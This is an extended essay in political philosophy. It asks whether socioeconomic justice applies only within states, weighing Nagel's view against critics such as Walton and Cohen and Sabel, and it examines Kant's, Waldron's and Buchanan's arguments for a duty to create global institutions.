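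Another answer to the puzzle is that part of justice comes before institutions. In a doctoral dissertation, Greetis argues that principles of distributive justice determine who can take part in an economy and in what role. If so, whom the principles cover depends on who is able to cooperate, not on who already belongs to an economy. Abizadeh similarly suggests in a footnote that demands of justice may arise wherever people ought to coordinate, even if they do not yet do so. He describes two societies with no trade or other contact, one of which poisons the other's lakes and food because it refuses to develop any scheme for coordinating action. It would be odd to excuse the polluters because there is no common institution, since refusing to create one is part of what they are doing wrong.

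Nagel can agree that they act wrongly. He counts basic rights as matters of justice in a broad sense, so creating a pollution authority could be a duty of justice even on his view. But he denies that a claim to economic equality belongs to the part of justice that precedes institutions. The pollution case does not show that it does, because the victims would have the same complaint if both societies were equally rich. This answer removes the contradiction, but a duty to build egalitarian institutions would still need an argument to support it.

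Finally, one might object that the puzzle refutes the existence reading, because Rawls's duty to build institutions would be empty if people owed one another nothing before the institutions existed. But on Nagel's view the duty would not be empty, because the citizens of a state without a public school system already share a sovereign and so can owe it to one another to create one. Nagel denies only that the duty extends to people who do not share a sovereign, and he need not accept every implication of Rawls's wording.

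Secession is a better test of the sovereignty condition. Suppose two islands share a government, and the richer one secedes because it no longer wants to share its revenue. On Nagel's view, the poorer islanders had claims of justice before the secession but, if the new state is fully independent, seem to have none afterwards. It is hard to believe that the richer islanders could cancel their obligations simply by leaving the state that gave rise to them.

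Nagel's comparison with marriage suggests a reply to the secession case. A person who has no duty to marry may still owe support after a divorce, and a people with no duty to enter a union may still not be free to leave it on any terms they like. The reply is reasonable, but it requires a standard for which separations are fair, and that standard must apply to people who no longer share a sovereign or whose shared sovereign is in dispute. Tan similarly says that the limits of distributive justice cannot coincide with political boundaries if the justice of those boundaries is in question. The secession case makes it harder to treat the present map of states as a fact prior to all questions of distribution, though it does not disprove the existence condition.

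### Rulers who claim no authority

One objection in A. J. Julius's 2006 reply to Nagel, *Nagel's Atlas*, concerns the requirement that an institution must use force in people's name before they have claims of socioeconomic justice against it. This requirement seems to let a tyrant escape such claims by no longer pretending to govern on his subjects' behalf. Abizadeh, citing Julius, calls this implication perverse, because it would mean that the closer a regime came to slavery, the less anyone could criticise it as unjust.

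Nagel uses a broad account of acting in someone's name to explain why justice applies to colonies and occupied countries. The account is meant to prevent rulers from being exempt from justice because they don't claim to act in their subjects' name. Abizadeh replies that it cannot do so completely. If the requirement adds anything to the use of force, some possible ruler must fail it, and that ruler would be exempt. Walton (2009), in *Justice, Authority, and the World Order*, also doubts that the account fits the history of colonial rule, since he thinks some colonial powers did not even implicitly claim to act in the name of the people they ruled.

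In Walton's own example, the tyrant who rules Country M bans opposition, has people tortured and builds monuments to himself while his subjects starve. He does not claim to be a legitimate guide for their actions. Walton expects nearly everyone to agree that Country M is unjust, and infers that justice cannot depend on what a ruler claims.

Country M is not the best example for this purpose, because Nagel can condemn it without mentioning socioeconomic justice. Torture and serfdom violate rights that people have under any government or none, and people who are starving fall below the humanitarian minimum. The main wrong in slavery is that one person treats another as property, and giving the slaves a larger share of the harvest would not change that.

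A better test is a conqueror who feeds everyone and tortures nobody, but gives most of the country's oil revenue to his own clan. He announces that he rules only because he has the larger army. Nagel can say that the conquest violated people's rights and that the conqueror should give up power. But while he remains, the rest of the population also seem to have a complaint about how he divides the oil money. It is hard to see why that complaint should depend on whether he admits his motives or makes patriotic speeches.

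Nagel's best reply is that a conqueror who runs courts and expects people to pay taxes and obey the law acts in his subjects' name, whatever he announces. This verdict is sensible, but it makes the test depend on what a system of rules requires of people rather than on what the rulers say about it. Some international rules might pass such a test, so Nagel can answer the objection about tyrants only by weakening his case about international bodies.

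Abizadeh makes a similar objection about borders. States use force to keep foreigners out, and this often affects foreigners' lives so profoundly that some sell everything they own and risk their lives to cross. Abizadeh thinks Nagel's defence of unequal treatment at the border "adds insult to injury", because it treats the failure to give foreigners any standing as a reason for owing them less.

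Nagel can point out that an order to stay away demands less than a legal system that regulates a person's work, property and taxes for life. A family does not owe a stranger a share of its income just because it locks its door. This point is fair for a single locked door but less convincing for borders in general, because border controls also help determine where people may work and on what terms, as Abizadeh says any migrant worker knows. The comparison also assumes that the family is entitled to everything in the house, and whether rich countries are entitled to all they have is part of the dispute.

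Abizadeh also finds a logical gap in Michael Blake's argument that states must justify coercion to the people they coerce, and that the justification must take account of how poor those people are compared with others. If Blake is right, coercion is enough to create a claim of distributive justice, but to exclude foreigners he must also show that nothing else can create one. Nagel's argument has the same gap. He explains why people who are both subjects and joint authors of the law should have claims to equal treatment, but a different relation might also create such claims, or weaker ones. Abizadeh reports that Blake replied privately that nobody has plausibly identified another source. That is a fair challenge to critics, but it does not show that no other source exists.

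### Whether justice can come in degrees

The philosopher Chris Bertram comments that Nagel's view has the silly consequence that global justice would not apply at all until the first morning of a world state, when it would suddenly apply in full. His comment appears in Harry (2005), *Nagel's Atlas*, a Crooked Timber blog post that recommends Julius's article of the same title. Bertram takes Julius to show that we need not choose between justice among fellow citizens only and a single strict standard for the whole world. Demands for redistribution could instead grow as people in different countries take on more projects together.

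Julius's view could also change what individuals owe. Harry writes in his post that Julius's view raises the question of whether Harry himself should give up some of his resources to people in poorer countries when states fail to redistribute, a question that does not arise for Nagel. He adds that Julius had not yet answered it. Nagel's humanitarian duties would still apply to individuals, so the two views probably differ most when the people abroad are poorer but not desperate.

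According to Walton, Julius bases his view on how people *co-opt* one another, that is, draw others into serving their purposes. Walton objects that Julius does not adequately explain why only some kinds of co-option require justification, or why simple coercion does not require it as well. Anyone who holds that justice comes in degrees must answer these questions to determine how much a given amount of trade or joint rule-making adds to what people owe.

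Nagel could also defend the sudden change. Many important duties begin all at once, such as a parent's duties when a child is born, and having a sovereign may likewise be all or nothing. But the European Union makes this view of sovereignty hard to maintain. James Wimberley, another commenter on the post, notes that EU law gives him a right to live in Spain and binds the Spanish courts and parliament, although the Union is not a state. If authority can be partial in this way, the demands that depend on it probably can be too.

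In *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?*, Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel give the most developed proposal for such partial demands. They distinguish two versions of the view that justice depends on the state. *Strong statism* holds that people owe only humanitarian concern to those with whom they share no state. *Weak statism* holds that only the full demands of equality require a state. Cohen and Sabel argue against Nagel's strong version and claim that existing global bodies already create demands that go beyond humanitarian aid but fall short of equality.

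Their examples include the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency that sets labour standards. Suppose it wrote safety rules for the machinery common in rich countries and ignored the dangers faced by workers in poor ones. Those workers could reasonably complain that an agency meant to protect all workers had not taken their interests into account. They could make this complaint without being starving and without demanding the same wages as workers in Germany.

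Nagel might say that the agency has merely failed to do the job governments pay it to do. An employee who neglects part of their job also does wrong, but we do not usually call that a social injustice. This reply would explain the complaint if the agency had broken its own charter. It would not explain the complaint if the governments had written the charter to exclude workers in poor countries, because the agency would then be doing what they had asked. The excluded workers would still seem to have a complaint, this time about the charter.

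Nagel's criticism of farm subsidies in rich countries also leaves some room for these intermediate demands. He treats it as a matter of humanity, but it is a judgement about the terms on which people may compete, which goes beyond giving food to the hungry. His argument about equality does not exclude weaker standards either, because a relation too weak to support a claim to equal treatment might still support a claim to have one's interests considered.

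Cohen and Sabel's argument gives only limited support to the duty to create global institutions. The workers can complain about the International Labour Organization because it already exists. If governments had never founded it, the workers could not base a complaint on its work, and we would need another reason to think governments should have founded it. The argument therefore mainly supports reforming existing global bodies and giving them the powers they need to treat people properly.

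### The World Trade Organization

Unlike Abizadeh and most cosmopolitans, Walton grants for the sake of argument Nagel's claim that socioeconomic justice arises only under an authority, but argues that the World Trade Organization (WTO) is already an authority of the right kind. He thinks that Nagel leaves the word "authority" ambiguous and that Nagel's conclusion does not follow on any plausible interpretation of it.

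Nagel might use "authority" to mean a body that people have authorised to rule them. But many governments have never received such authorisation, so their subjects would have no claims of justice. He might instead mean a body that claims a right to obedience, as much of what he writes suggests. Country M would then fall outside justice because its ruler claims no such right, whereas the United Nations does seem to claim this kind of authority, especially over human rights. Walton therefore prefers to treat any body as an authority if people have no acceptable way of avoiding its rules. Tyrannies and ordinary states both meet this condition.

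On this definition, a legal right to leave does not make an institution voluntary. Walton cites David Hume's criticism of the idea that residents consent to a government by not emigrating. A passenger who did not choose to board a ship does not accept the captain's rules voluntarily just because he is free to jump into the sea. Most people cannot easily emigrate, and they usually obey their state for lack of a better option.

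Walton thinks members of the WTO are in a similar position. A country may leave, but it would lose its guarantee that other members will not discriminate against its exports, and competitors could take its markets. He adds that countries outside the WTO struggle to get help from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. When he wrote, no member had ever tried to withdraw, though members constantly complained about the rules, and other countries were making large sacrifices to join.

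Some countries were outside the WTO, which might suggest that membership is optional. Walton replies that they suffered for it, citing North Korea's isolation and Turkmenistan's poverty. This is weak evidence because both countries had repressive governments and closed economies, so it is hard to know how much of their trouble came from being outside the WTO. His comparison with domestic law is more convincing. A few people defy the law or emigrate, but nobody concludes that obeying the state is voluntary for everyone else.

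Nagel's best reply is to distinguish a penalty from a lost benefit. Walton mentions someone who would receive a billion pounds for tying another person's shoelaces. Refusing would be extremely expensive, but it would be strange to say that the offer forces anyone to accept. Nagel could say that countries outside the WTO likewise miss out on a very good offer. Whether this is right depends on what access to world markets countries are entitled to, which is one of the questions a theory of global justice has to answer. Walton thinks that in some cases the alternatives are unacceptable on any reasonable standard. A small country that pays for imported medicine by selling a single crop is probably in that position.

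Whether the WTO binds its most powerful members is less clear. The United States refused to approve new judges for the WTO's appeals body, which left it unable to hear cases from December 2019. Governments could then avoid complying with rulings against them much more easily. A sovereign state, by contrast, can usually enforce its laws even against its richest citizens. The WTO may be unavoidable for small exporters but close to optional for the largest economies. This makes the WTO less like a state but hardly weakens the small exporters' complaint, since they must live under rules that others can block.

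Nagel could also say that the WTO binds governments, not people. A farmer in Kenya obeys Kenyan law, and if that law reflects a trade agreement, the farmer should complain to the Kenyan government, which signed it. This is a good reply when the government had a real choice. If Walton is right that it had none, the Kenyan government can do little about the complaint, and it makes more sense for the farmer to complain to the countries that wrote the rules.

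Even if Walton's argument succeeds, it shows less than many cosmopolitans want. People could demand fair treatment in the WTO's trade rules without having a claim to equal schooling or healthcare across the world. Still, the demand would be hard to confine to trade. When a state opens its markets and puts some workers out of a job, it can use taxes to compensate them. The WTO cannot tax, so if its rules impose unfair losses, its members may have to create another body or fund to make up for them. The duty to create it would then arise from institutions that already exist, and Nagel's own premise about authority would support it.

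### Which of Nagel's premises survive

The objections do not refute the simplest part of Hobbes's argument, that a just social order depends on large numbers of people coordinating and that they need assurance that others will cooperate. The claim that only a sovereign can provide this assurance is too strong for limited tasks, though it may be true of large-scale redistribution. In either case, a sovereign would be only a means to a just social order.

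The objections also fail to refute Nagel's claim that arbitrary inequalities need a special justification only among people who stand in some relation to one another. Cosmopolitans who think justice is owed to everyone as such reject this claim, but Abizadeh, Julius and Walton mostly argue about which relation matters, and none of them shows that no relation is needed. Nagel's account of the relation is more vulnerable. It still explains well why citizens have strong claims on one another, but the examples of the conqueror and the WTO make it hard to believe that only rules imposed in people's name can give rise to claims of socioeconomic justice.

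Nagel's view that existing international bodies do not put the world's population in the same relation as fellow citizens is still defensible, because none of them governs as much of people's lives as a state does. This view supports the conclusion that people do not yet owe one another full economic equality across borders, but not his stronger conclusion that no standards of socioeconomic justice apply across borders at all. Weak statism is therefore much easier to defend than the sovereignty condition as Nagel states it.

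Nagel also holds that nobody has a duty to enter into a shared political order with outsiders. This premise is largely independent of his others. Even if only people who already share a state owe one another full equality, people who do not share one might have some other duty to create it. The objections to the sovereignty condition do not settle whether such a duty exists.

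## Arguments for a duty to build institutions

There are two main arguments that people who share no state still have a duty to create common institutions. The eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that people who cannot avoid affecting one another do wrong by living without shared laws. The American philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that we owe all human beings equal concern, and that this requires us to help give everyone access to just institutions. Unlike Kant's argument, Buchanan's also applies to people who do not affect one another.

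### Kant on living without common law

Suppose two families farm on opposite banks of a stream in a place with no government. In a dry summer there is not enough water for both. One family has used the stream for longer and believes this gives it a prior right. The other believes they should divide the water according to how many people need it. Both families are honest, and each would take less if it thought justice required it. But neither has the authority to decide the question for the other, so either one must give in or they must fight.

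Kant thought there is something wrong with this situation even before anybody fights. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who live near one another cannot avoid making claims to the same land, water and other goods.
2. They will sometimes disagree about what justice requires, even if they all mean well.
3. Without common law, each may act on their own judgement, so nobody's rights are secure.
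4. People who choose to remain in this condition wrong their neighbours, because they make their neighbours' rights depend on their own private judgement.
5. Only a common authority that makes law, judges disputes and enforces its decisions can end this condition.
6. So people who cannot avoid one another must set up such an authority, and each may compel the others to join it.

This argument differs from the one Nagel takes from Hobbes because it does not depend on a fear of cheating. Hobbes's problem would disappear if everyone could trust the others to keep their agreements, but the families by the stream have not agreed on anything. In a passage Waldron quotes, Kant says that however good-natured people were, they would still be insecure, since each would have the right to do "what seems just and good to him".

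Kant's claim that people wrong their neighbours by remaining without law is the easiest to doubt. Two friendly families might share a stream for decades without a dispute, and it would be strange to say that they had been wronging each other all that time. Kant's argument is based on freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*, he held that every rational being has an innate right to freedom and a duty to enter a civil condition to realise and preserve it. Without law, each family's access to water depends on the other's goodwill. This dependence is a reasonable ground for complaint when the stakes are high, but a weaker one when people seldom quarrel, so the duty is probably more urgent in some places than Kant's general statement suggests.

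Scholars also disagree about what kind of duty this is. Capps and Rivers (2024), in *The Postulate of Public Right*, emphasise that Kant treats the need to enter a legal condition as a postulate of practical reason, which suggests that he did not base it on a prediction about how violent people would be. *Morality, Right, and Responsibility* (2026) describes a continuing debate over whether Kant counts Right, meaning the public law that a state enforces, as part of morality. If he does not, turning his duty into a natural duty like Rawls's would require a further argument. Waldron reads Kant's duty as a moral one, and the argument is plausible on that reading, whatever Kant intended.

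If Kant is right, a duty of justice can exist before the institutions of justice do. The families owe it to each other to create a court because each already wrongs the other by refusing to have one. They owe each other an authority that can settle who may use the water, but it does not follow that this authority must make them equally rich. Nagel can therefore accept much of the argument, since he also thinks that people must leave the state of nature. He disagrees with a thoroughgoing Kantian about whether states are themselves in a state of nature with one another.

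### Kant on a league of states

In his 1795 essay *On Perpetual Peace*, translated by Ian Johnston, Kant (2012) writes that nations injure one another merely by living close together without law, and that each can and should demand, for its own security, that the others join it under a constitution like that of a state. He ridicules rulers who think their majesty consists in being subject to no law. He observes that governments cite writers on international law, such as Hugo Grotius, to justify starting wars, but that no state has ever given up its plans because of their arguments. He thinks these writers' codes have no legal force because states are under no common power.

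Kant recommends a federation of free states, which states join voluntarily to keep the peace while remaining independent. This is surprising because his argument seems to imply that states must form a world state and may force each other into it. He gives several reasons for preferring a federation, some much better than others.

One of Kant's objections to a single state of many nations is that it would be a contradiction. A state has some people who make laws and others who obey them, so he thinks that nations under one state would become one nation and no longer have rights against each other. This is a reason against a merger but not against a common authority with limited powers. Individuals remain separate people under one government, and the Swiss cantons still have their own laws and parliaments under a federal constitution.

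Kant also feared that a world state would become despotic and finally collapse into anarchy, because he expected laws to lose their force as the territory under one government grew. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls rejected a world government for much the same reason. The part about size is less convincing than it was in 1795, since India, a democracy with many faults, now governs more people than lived on earth in Kant's day. But a bad world state would still be dangerous, because nobody could flee to another country and no other country could oppose it.

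Finally, Kant held that a state differs from an individual in the state of nature because it already has a lawful constitution at home, so others may not force it to accept a wider one. This fits the preliminary articles of the same essay, which describe a state as a society of people, not a possession, and forbid states to interfere by force in another state's constitution unless that state has split in two and fallen into anarchy. The distinction is sensible because a farmer who forces his neighbour to accept a court creates law where there was none, while a country that conquers its neighbour for the same purpose first destroys a legal order that may have been protecting people quite well. This is a good reason not to force states to join a common authority, but it gives states no reason to stay out.

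Kant's readers disagree about whether his voluntary league of states is consistent with the rest of his theory. Jürgen Habermas thinks it is not, because if members are free to leave, peace still depends on their goodwill, and Kant had said that goodwill is not enough between individuals. Pauline Kleingeld reads the league as a first step. On her interpretation, Kant's ideal remains a world federation with the power to enforce its laws, but states must join it voluntarily, and the league could prepare them to do so. Arthur Ripstein argues that the cases of states and individuals were never parallel. He compares a state's territory to a person's body, but individuals also need to acquire property, and he thinks a full government is necessary because of disputes about acquiring it.

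Kleingeld's reading is probably the closest to the text, since Kant says later in the essay that a world republic would be correct in theory and calls the league a substitute for it. Ripstein's comparison works better for land borders than for the high seas, where states do compete to acquire things that nobody owns yet. But this disagreement matters less for limited global bodies. A court that settles disputes over fishing grounds could hardly become a universal despotism, and it would leave its members as separate as before. Kant's argument from proximity therefore supports such a court more clearly than it supports a world state, provided states join voluntarily.

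### Waldron on starting with neighbours

Waldron uses Kant's argument to defend Rawls's natural duty of justice. He mainly asks why people should obey the state they live in, but he thinks the duty to obey existing institutions and the duty to create missing ones have the same source.

Waldron begins by criticising the comparison Rawls draws at the start of *A Theory of Justice*, when he calls justice the first virtue of institutions, as truth is of theories. A proposed theory should be true, but nobody does wrong by proposing no theory. Waldron thinks justice is different. People without courts cannot claim to have met the demands of justice merely because they have no unjust courts. They must pursue justice whether or not they have institutions, and they must establish institutions if they need them to do so.

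He gives two reasons why people need institutions. First, like Kant, he thinks that people with different views of justice will come into conflict, which adds violence, suffering and anxiety to the original injustice. Second, people who agree about justice still need to coordinate, and he thinks, much as Nagel does, that an institution with authority over many people can assure each of them that the others will do their part.

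In a footnote, Waldron acknowledges that the American philosopher Robert Nozick would reject the step from justice to institutions. Suppose Ann has a right that Ben not attack her. On Nozick's view, that right alone gives Carol neither a duty to restrain Ben nor a justification for doing so. If so, Carol can respect everybody's rights without helping to found a police force. Kant's premise about proximity partly answers this objection. Carol and Ann also have claims that may conflict, so Carol is not just a bystander and owes Ann a way of settling them. But this answer does not apply to people who live so far away that their claims never conflict with Carol's.

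Waldron's most useful addition is to explain why institutions may at first serve only some people. He imagines a father, Hobbes, who divides a cake equally among his five children while Calvin, the child next door, watches over the fence. Calvin points out that if each child gets an equal amount, he should get a slice too. Hobbes replies that he meant each of *his* children. Waldron calls such a principle *range-limited* because it covers the claims of only certain people. The limit may be arbitrary, but it may also be justified, for instance if Calvin's parents have already given him cake or the parents in the neighbourhood have agreed that each will serve their own children.

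Waldron is uneasy that a national welfare system is range-limited in the same way. When he wrote, the poorest person in New Zealand was considerably better off than most people in Bangladesh. He says that anyone who defends a principle that applies only to New Zealanders must at least have an argument that takes the Bangladeshis into account.

Waldron himself argues that people cannot safely wait until they know about every possible conflict before they settle any. They should quickly form a legal order with their immediate neighbours, with whom their conflicts will be most frequent and dangerous. This settlement is provisional, and people must extend the law as they interact over greater distances and new conflicts arise. Suppose two countries have always fished in separate waters, and each has a fair system of quotas for its own boats. When larger ships allow both fleets to reach the same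 fish, the fleets can together destroy the stock even if every boat keeps to its quota. The reason each country had for regulating its own fishermen is then a reason for the two to regulate fishing jointly. Waldron's argument for starting with neighbours therefore also supports creating institutions with more distant people once conflicts with them arise.

Waldron thinks that everyone has a duty not to sabotage just institutions in other countries, but he doubts whether it binds a Bangladeshi who interferes with New Zealand's system to bring about a just global one. New Zealanders have claims of justice under their system only against each other, so they are in no position to complain. The exception covers only interference that makes a global system more likely, and it does not cover the French, who Waldron assumes are better off with separate national systems than with any just global one.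 If he is right, the citizens of rich countries cannot expect everyone else to respect their institutions while they oppose wider ones.

How far the law must extend depends on what counts as a conflict. A farmer in Bangladesh does not compete with a New Zealand sheep farmer for the same field, but New Zealand claims the right to keep everyone else off its territory, including the Bangladeshi farmer, and Waldron notes that Kant thought the human race shares the earth's surface. If such exclusion is a conflict, Kant's argument already covers the whole world. If only actual disputes count, it supports common institutions for particular matters, such as fishing, in which people from different countries get in each other's way. The narrower reading is safer, because many people will doubt that they are in conflict with someone merely because their country keeps that person out.

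### Buchanan's argument from equal concern

*Distributive Justice*, a survey, defines *interactionism* as the view that we owe duties of justice only to people with whom we interact. Kant's duty to leave the state of nature has a similar limit. Buchanan's duty has no such limit, so unlike Kant's argument, it could give us a reason to help people whose lives have little to do with ours.

Buchanan (2002), in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, defends what he calls the *Robust Natural Duty of Justice*, a limited duty to help ensure that all persons have access to institutions that protect their basic human rights. His argument has these steps:

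1. We owe all persons equal concern and respect.
2. This requires us to help prevent violations of their rights, as well as to refrain from violating those rights ourselves.
3. Only just institutions can ensure that people's basic human rights are safe.
4. So everyone must help to ensure that all persons have access to such institutions, as long as the cost is not excessive.
5. Anyone who fails to do this wrongs the people who go without protection, so the duty is one of justice and not of charity.
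6. Nobody has a right not to be coerced into performing a duty of justice as basic as this one.

Few people would deny that human rights need institutions to protect them. The claim that equal respect requires us to help is more controversial, and Buchanan defends it by considering what denying it would mean. Suppose a bystander could prevent a murder, without risk or sacrifice, by signalling to a nearby policeman. If he does nothing, he can hardly claim to respect the victim as an equal just because he did not attack her himself.

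Buchanan also argues from the importance of rights. If there is a human right against religious discrimination, a government may not discriminate even when discriminating would make society considerably better off. People who accept this think everyone has an extremely important interest in practising their religion freely. It would be odd for them to add that nobody else need do anything to protect that interest.

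These arguments are a good answer to anyone who thinks, like Nozick, that rights require only restraint, but they are weaker evidence for a duty to build institutions. In the example, the policeman already exists, and signalling him requires no sacrifice and is certain to work. Someone who wants a global human rights court has no court to call on, and a contribution to founding one may be expensive and achieve nothing. A closer comparison is a town without police, where the residents could hire a watchman if most of them paid a small sum. If the others are ready to pay, a resident who refuses seems to show too little concern for the people being attacked. But if nobody else is interested, it is less clear what she should do with her money. The argument therefore supports a duty to do one's part in a scheme that has some prospect of working, which is a weaker duty than one to do whatever might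 help.

Buchanan calls his duty "robust" to distinguish it from Rawls's, which he says requires support only for just institutions that already exist and apply to us. This description leaves out Rawls's duty to help build new ones, so the difference is smaller than Buchanan suggests, though still considerable. Rawls does not say for whom people must further just arrangements, and someone who had helped to reform their own country might reasonably think they had done enough. Buchanan says the institutions must be accessible to *all persons*, so the duty continues as long as anyone lacks protection. He also justifies the duty more directly than Rawls does with his point about coherence, because he bases it on what we owe to the people who need the institutions.

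Buchanan's duty is less demanding in another respect, because it concerns institutions that protect basic human rights, and these might leave large inequalities between countries. He can therefore defend it without refuting the sovereignty condition. Nagel would probably resist Buchanan's claim that we owe everyone access to institutions as a matter of justice, but because Nagel accepts a humanitarian minimum, the two would agree about many of the institutions that the world's poorest people need most.

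Buchanan compares his argument with one by Christopher Wellman, who starts from the more modest premise that justice requires us to protect others from peril when doing so is not too burdensome. Buchanan objects that if "peril" means physical danger, the premise justifies only a minimal state that keeps people safe, and if it means human rights violations in general, the premise is no longer so modest. This is a problem for Wellman, who wants to justify a liberal state. It would be less of a problem for someone who wanted to justify only a global body that protects people from war or epidemics, since they could avoid most disputes about which human rights there are.

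### What Buchanan's duty would commit people to

If Buchanan is right, people have to give up some common beliefs about their own resources and about foreign policy. Suppose a government taxes its citizens to pay for courts in a country recovering from a civil war. A citizen may object that the money is hers and that she would rather not give it. On Buchanan's view, if the tax is not excessive and the courts are needed to protect people's rights, the government does not wrong her merely by making her pay. According to its publisher's description, *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (Buchanan 2004) also rejects the view that a state may base its foreign policy exclusively on the national interest. A government could still look after its own citizens, but it could not justify refusing to support an international court simply by saying that they would gain nothing from it.

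Buchanan holds that a ruler is justified in exercising political power only if the ruler does a credible job of protecting the basic human rights of everyone subject to that power, respects those rights in the process, and has not wrongly displaced a legitimate ruler. He also requires democratic authorisation where institutions make it possible. On this view, serving justice is not enough to justify using force, so one country may not conquer another simply because it promises to run better courts.

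The step from a moral duty to an enforceable one is the weakest part of the argument. Buchanan reasons that human rights protect people's interests for their own sake, so a person who could easily have prevented a violation wrongs the victim, as the violator does. He then says it is reasonable to conclude that the duty is one of justice unless someone can give a principled account of the difference between justice and charity that shows otherwise. His opponents could just as well ask him for such an account. The example of the policeman does not help, because the bystander can signal without using any resources, so the question of whose resources they are does not arise. In Valentini's example, Jenny meets a malnourished stranger abroad and would have to spend her own money to help him. One can think that she ought to help but that nobody may force her to. Similarly, one can accept that equal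 respect requires us to help build institutions without accepting that others may compel us to.

### Simmons and the philosophers' institute

Even if some people have a duty to found a just institution, others may have no duty to comply with it. Simmons (1979) uses an invented example in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* to argue that they do not.

Simmons imagines that some people in Montana set up an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers. It uses members' dues to distribute papers, create jobs and pay unemployment benefits, all strictly according to the demands of justice. The institute then expands eastward and asks Simmons for dues. It "applies" to him in the weak sense that it is for philosophers and he is one. But he thinks he has no duty to pay, because people cannot create a moral bond simply by forcing an institution on him.

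He then makes the institute more like a state. Social pressure has driven all philosophers onto a reservation in Gary, Indiana, where the institute punishes plagiarism and other offences. A child who grows up there lives under its rules and benefits from them. Simmons thinks that even this does not give the child a duty to comply, because being born somewhere is not something she has done. If she had consented to the rules, held office or willingly accepted substantial benefits, she would have an obligation, but it would come from those acts, whether or not the institute was just.

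Simmons accepts Rawls's claim that people have a natural duty to support and help form just institutions when this is not very inconvenient. He denies only that they have a natural duty to comply with them. This is a strange combination, because institutions depend on people following their rules. Everyone would have to help found a just institution, but once it existed, only those who had consented to it, or had bound themselves in some similar way, would have to do what it required.

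Waldron replies that an institution can be just because it deals fairly with those involved in it, or because it does something that justice requires somebody to do. The philosophers' institute distributes its benefits fairly, but it is not just in the second sense, since philosophers are not entitled to special help. Waldron suspects that this is why we agree with Simmons about the example. He asks us to imagine instead that the people in Montana set up an institute for the homeless, and that homeless people are entitled to much more than they receive. If the institute is effective and nobody else in the country is addressing the problem justly, Waldron thinks we may be bound to send it the amount it asks for. He grants that this conclusion is uncomfortable but wonders whether our discomfort comes from bad faith about justice.

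Waldron's reply explains the original example well, but it does not show that a self-appointed body may set everyone's contribution. Homeless people may be entitled to help even if a few people in Montana have no right to decide how much each of us pays. Waldron himself says most of us think an institution is just only if the people subject to it can settle their disagreements about justice by some form of voting. The institute gives them no vote, so it may fail this test. Still, someone who receives its letter cannot dismiss it just because she never agreed to join. If she has a duty of justice to the homeless and no other scheme is working, she should pay, contribute in another way that is about as useful, or try to start a better scheme.

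Whether people owe obedience to a new institution may also matter less than Simmons suggests. Buchanan distinguishes between whether a body is justified in making and enforcing rules and whether people owe that body obedience. Health inspectors who close a poisoned well do not wrong its owner, even if he never promised to obey them. He also has an excellent reason to keep it closed, though he may owe this to his neighbours and not to the inspectors. A just institution could therefore act permissibly, and people could have strong moral reasons to comply with it, even if Simmons is right that its justice alone does not give it a right to their obedience.

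### A global body that only some states have founded

New global institutions rarely start with every country as a member, so their founders often face the problem Simmons describes. Suppose forty governments set up an agency to detect outbreaks of dangerous diseases. Its rules require countries to report any outbreak within a day, admit inspectors and pay a fee based on national income. The founders then announce that the rules apply to all countries.

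The forty founders have made promises to each other, so they have to comply even on Simmons's account. He would say that the announcement creates no obligation for anyone else, and Waldron would agree that an announcement is not enough by itself. But Waldron would add that if the agency is just, all other governments have at least a duty not to undermine it, for instance by bribing its inspectors.

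Whether outsiders must do more than this depends on the rule. A government that hides an outbreak seriously endangers people in neighbouring countries and probably wrongs them whether or not the agency exists. The agency only clarifies whom the government should tell and how soon. The fee is different, because nobody had a duty to pay that sum before the agency set it. Waldron's argument gives outsiders a good reason to pay if the agency is effective, the fee is fair and no other body does the same work. This reason is much weaker if the founders keep all the votes or concentrate on the diseases that worry rich countries. The agency would then be more like the philosophers' institute, which asks outsiders to pay for something its founders happen to want.

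Founders who want others to comply should therefore let them join on fair terms and give them a say in the rules. A country that refuses such an offer has a weaker objection than one that never received it. It may still object that it never consented, but few institutions could survive if that were enough. Buchanan argues that no government has ever had, or is likely to have, the consent of even most of its citizens. In *Justification and Legitimacy*, a later book, Simmons still explains political membership by the morally permissible ways people leave their natural condition, and he concludes that most people have no general obligation to obey their own state. His objection therefore applies to states as well as to global institutions. Anyone who thinks people can have duties to a state they never agreed to needs another reason to deny that countries can have similar duties to a global body.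 In *Global Warming and Our Natural Duties of Justice*, Maltais (2008) similarly argues that familiar liberal defences of the state also support a duty to create a global authority.

Two groups of countries might also found rival agencies. Waldron would favour whichever stands out as the one to support, and he suggests that it may stand out because it has more power or more popular support. These can conflict, since a few rich countries with the better laboratories might back one agency while most of the world's people prefer the other. Waldron does not say which should prevail, but the reason for having a single agency is to make the system work, so it would usually be best to merge the two or at least make them share their information.

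Finally, the two arguments have different implications for countries that refuse to join on any terms. Kant thought that individuals may compel their neighbours to enter a legal order but that states may not compel other states. Buchanan's premise is that nobody has a right to resist being made to fulfil such duties. If this also held for governments, it would remove one objection to pressuring them, but it would not show that a particular form of pressure was wise or proportionate.

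### When there is a duty to build

Kant and Buchanan start from different premises, but in the forms that Waldron and Buchanan defend, both arguments support a duty to build an institution only under four conditions:

1. Claims of justice are at stake.
2. People cannot secure these claims without a common institution.
3. An acceptable institution is attainable.
4. The cost to those who would have to build it is reasonable.

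The two arguments differ most about which claims of justice matter. For a Kantian, they are the claims of people who affect one another and have no impartial way of settling their rights, while for Buchanan they are everyone's basic human rights. A dispute over fish may therefore create a duty under the Kantian argument even if nobody's human rights are in danger, but the abuse of people by a remote dictator may create one only under Buchanan's. Neither argument covers many other good projects, such as a world orchestra, because nobody has a claim of justice to them.

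The duty holds only where a common institution is needed, so it does not apply where something simpler would do. If two countries can stop criminals from escaping across their border by signing an extradition treaty, they have no duty to found a court. Kant hoped to prevent many wars by reforming states from within, because he thought that citizens who must fight and pay for a war would be slow to consent to it, and in a republic their consent is required. A common institution counts as needed if people's claims will remain seriously insecure without it and the alternatives are clearly worse. Requiring proof that every alternative must fail would be too strict.

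An institution is attainable only if it has a realistic chance of working, and Waldron says that nobody is morally bound to support one that is sure to fail merely because it would be just. He also thinks that people need assurance that enough others will comply before an institution's rules bind them. This is reasonable for an institution that already exists, but founders cannot have such assurance before they begin, so requiring it would mean that there was never a duty to start one. A better test is whether the institution would have a good chance of working if those who share the duty took the first steps, such as negotiating terms or offering to join if enough others do.

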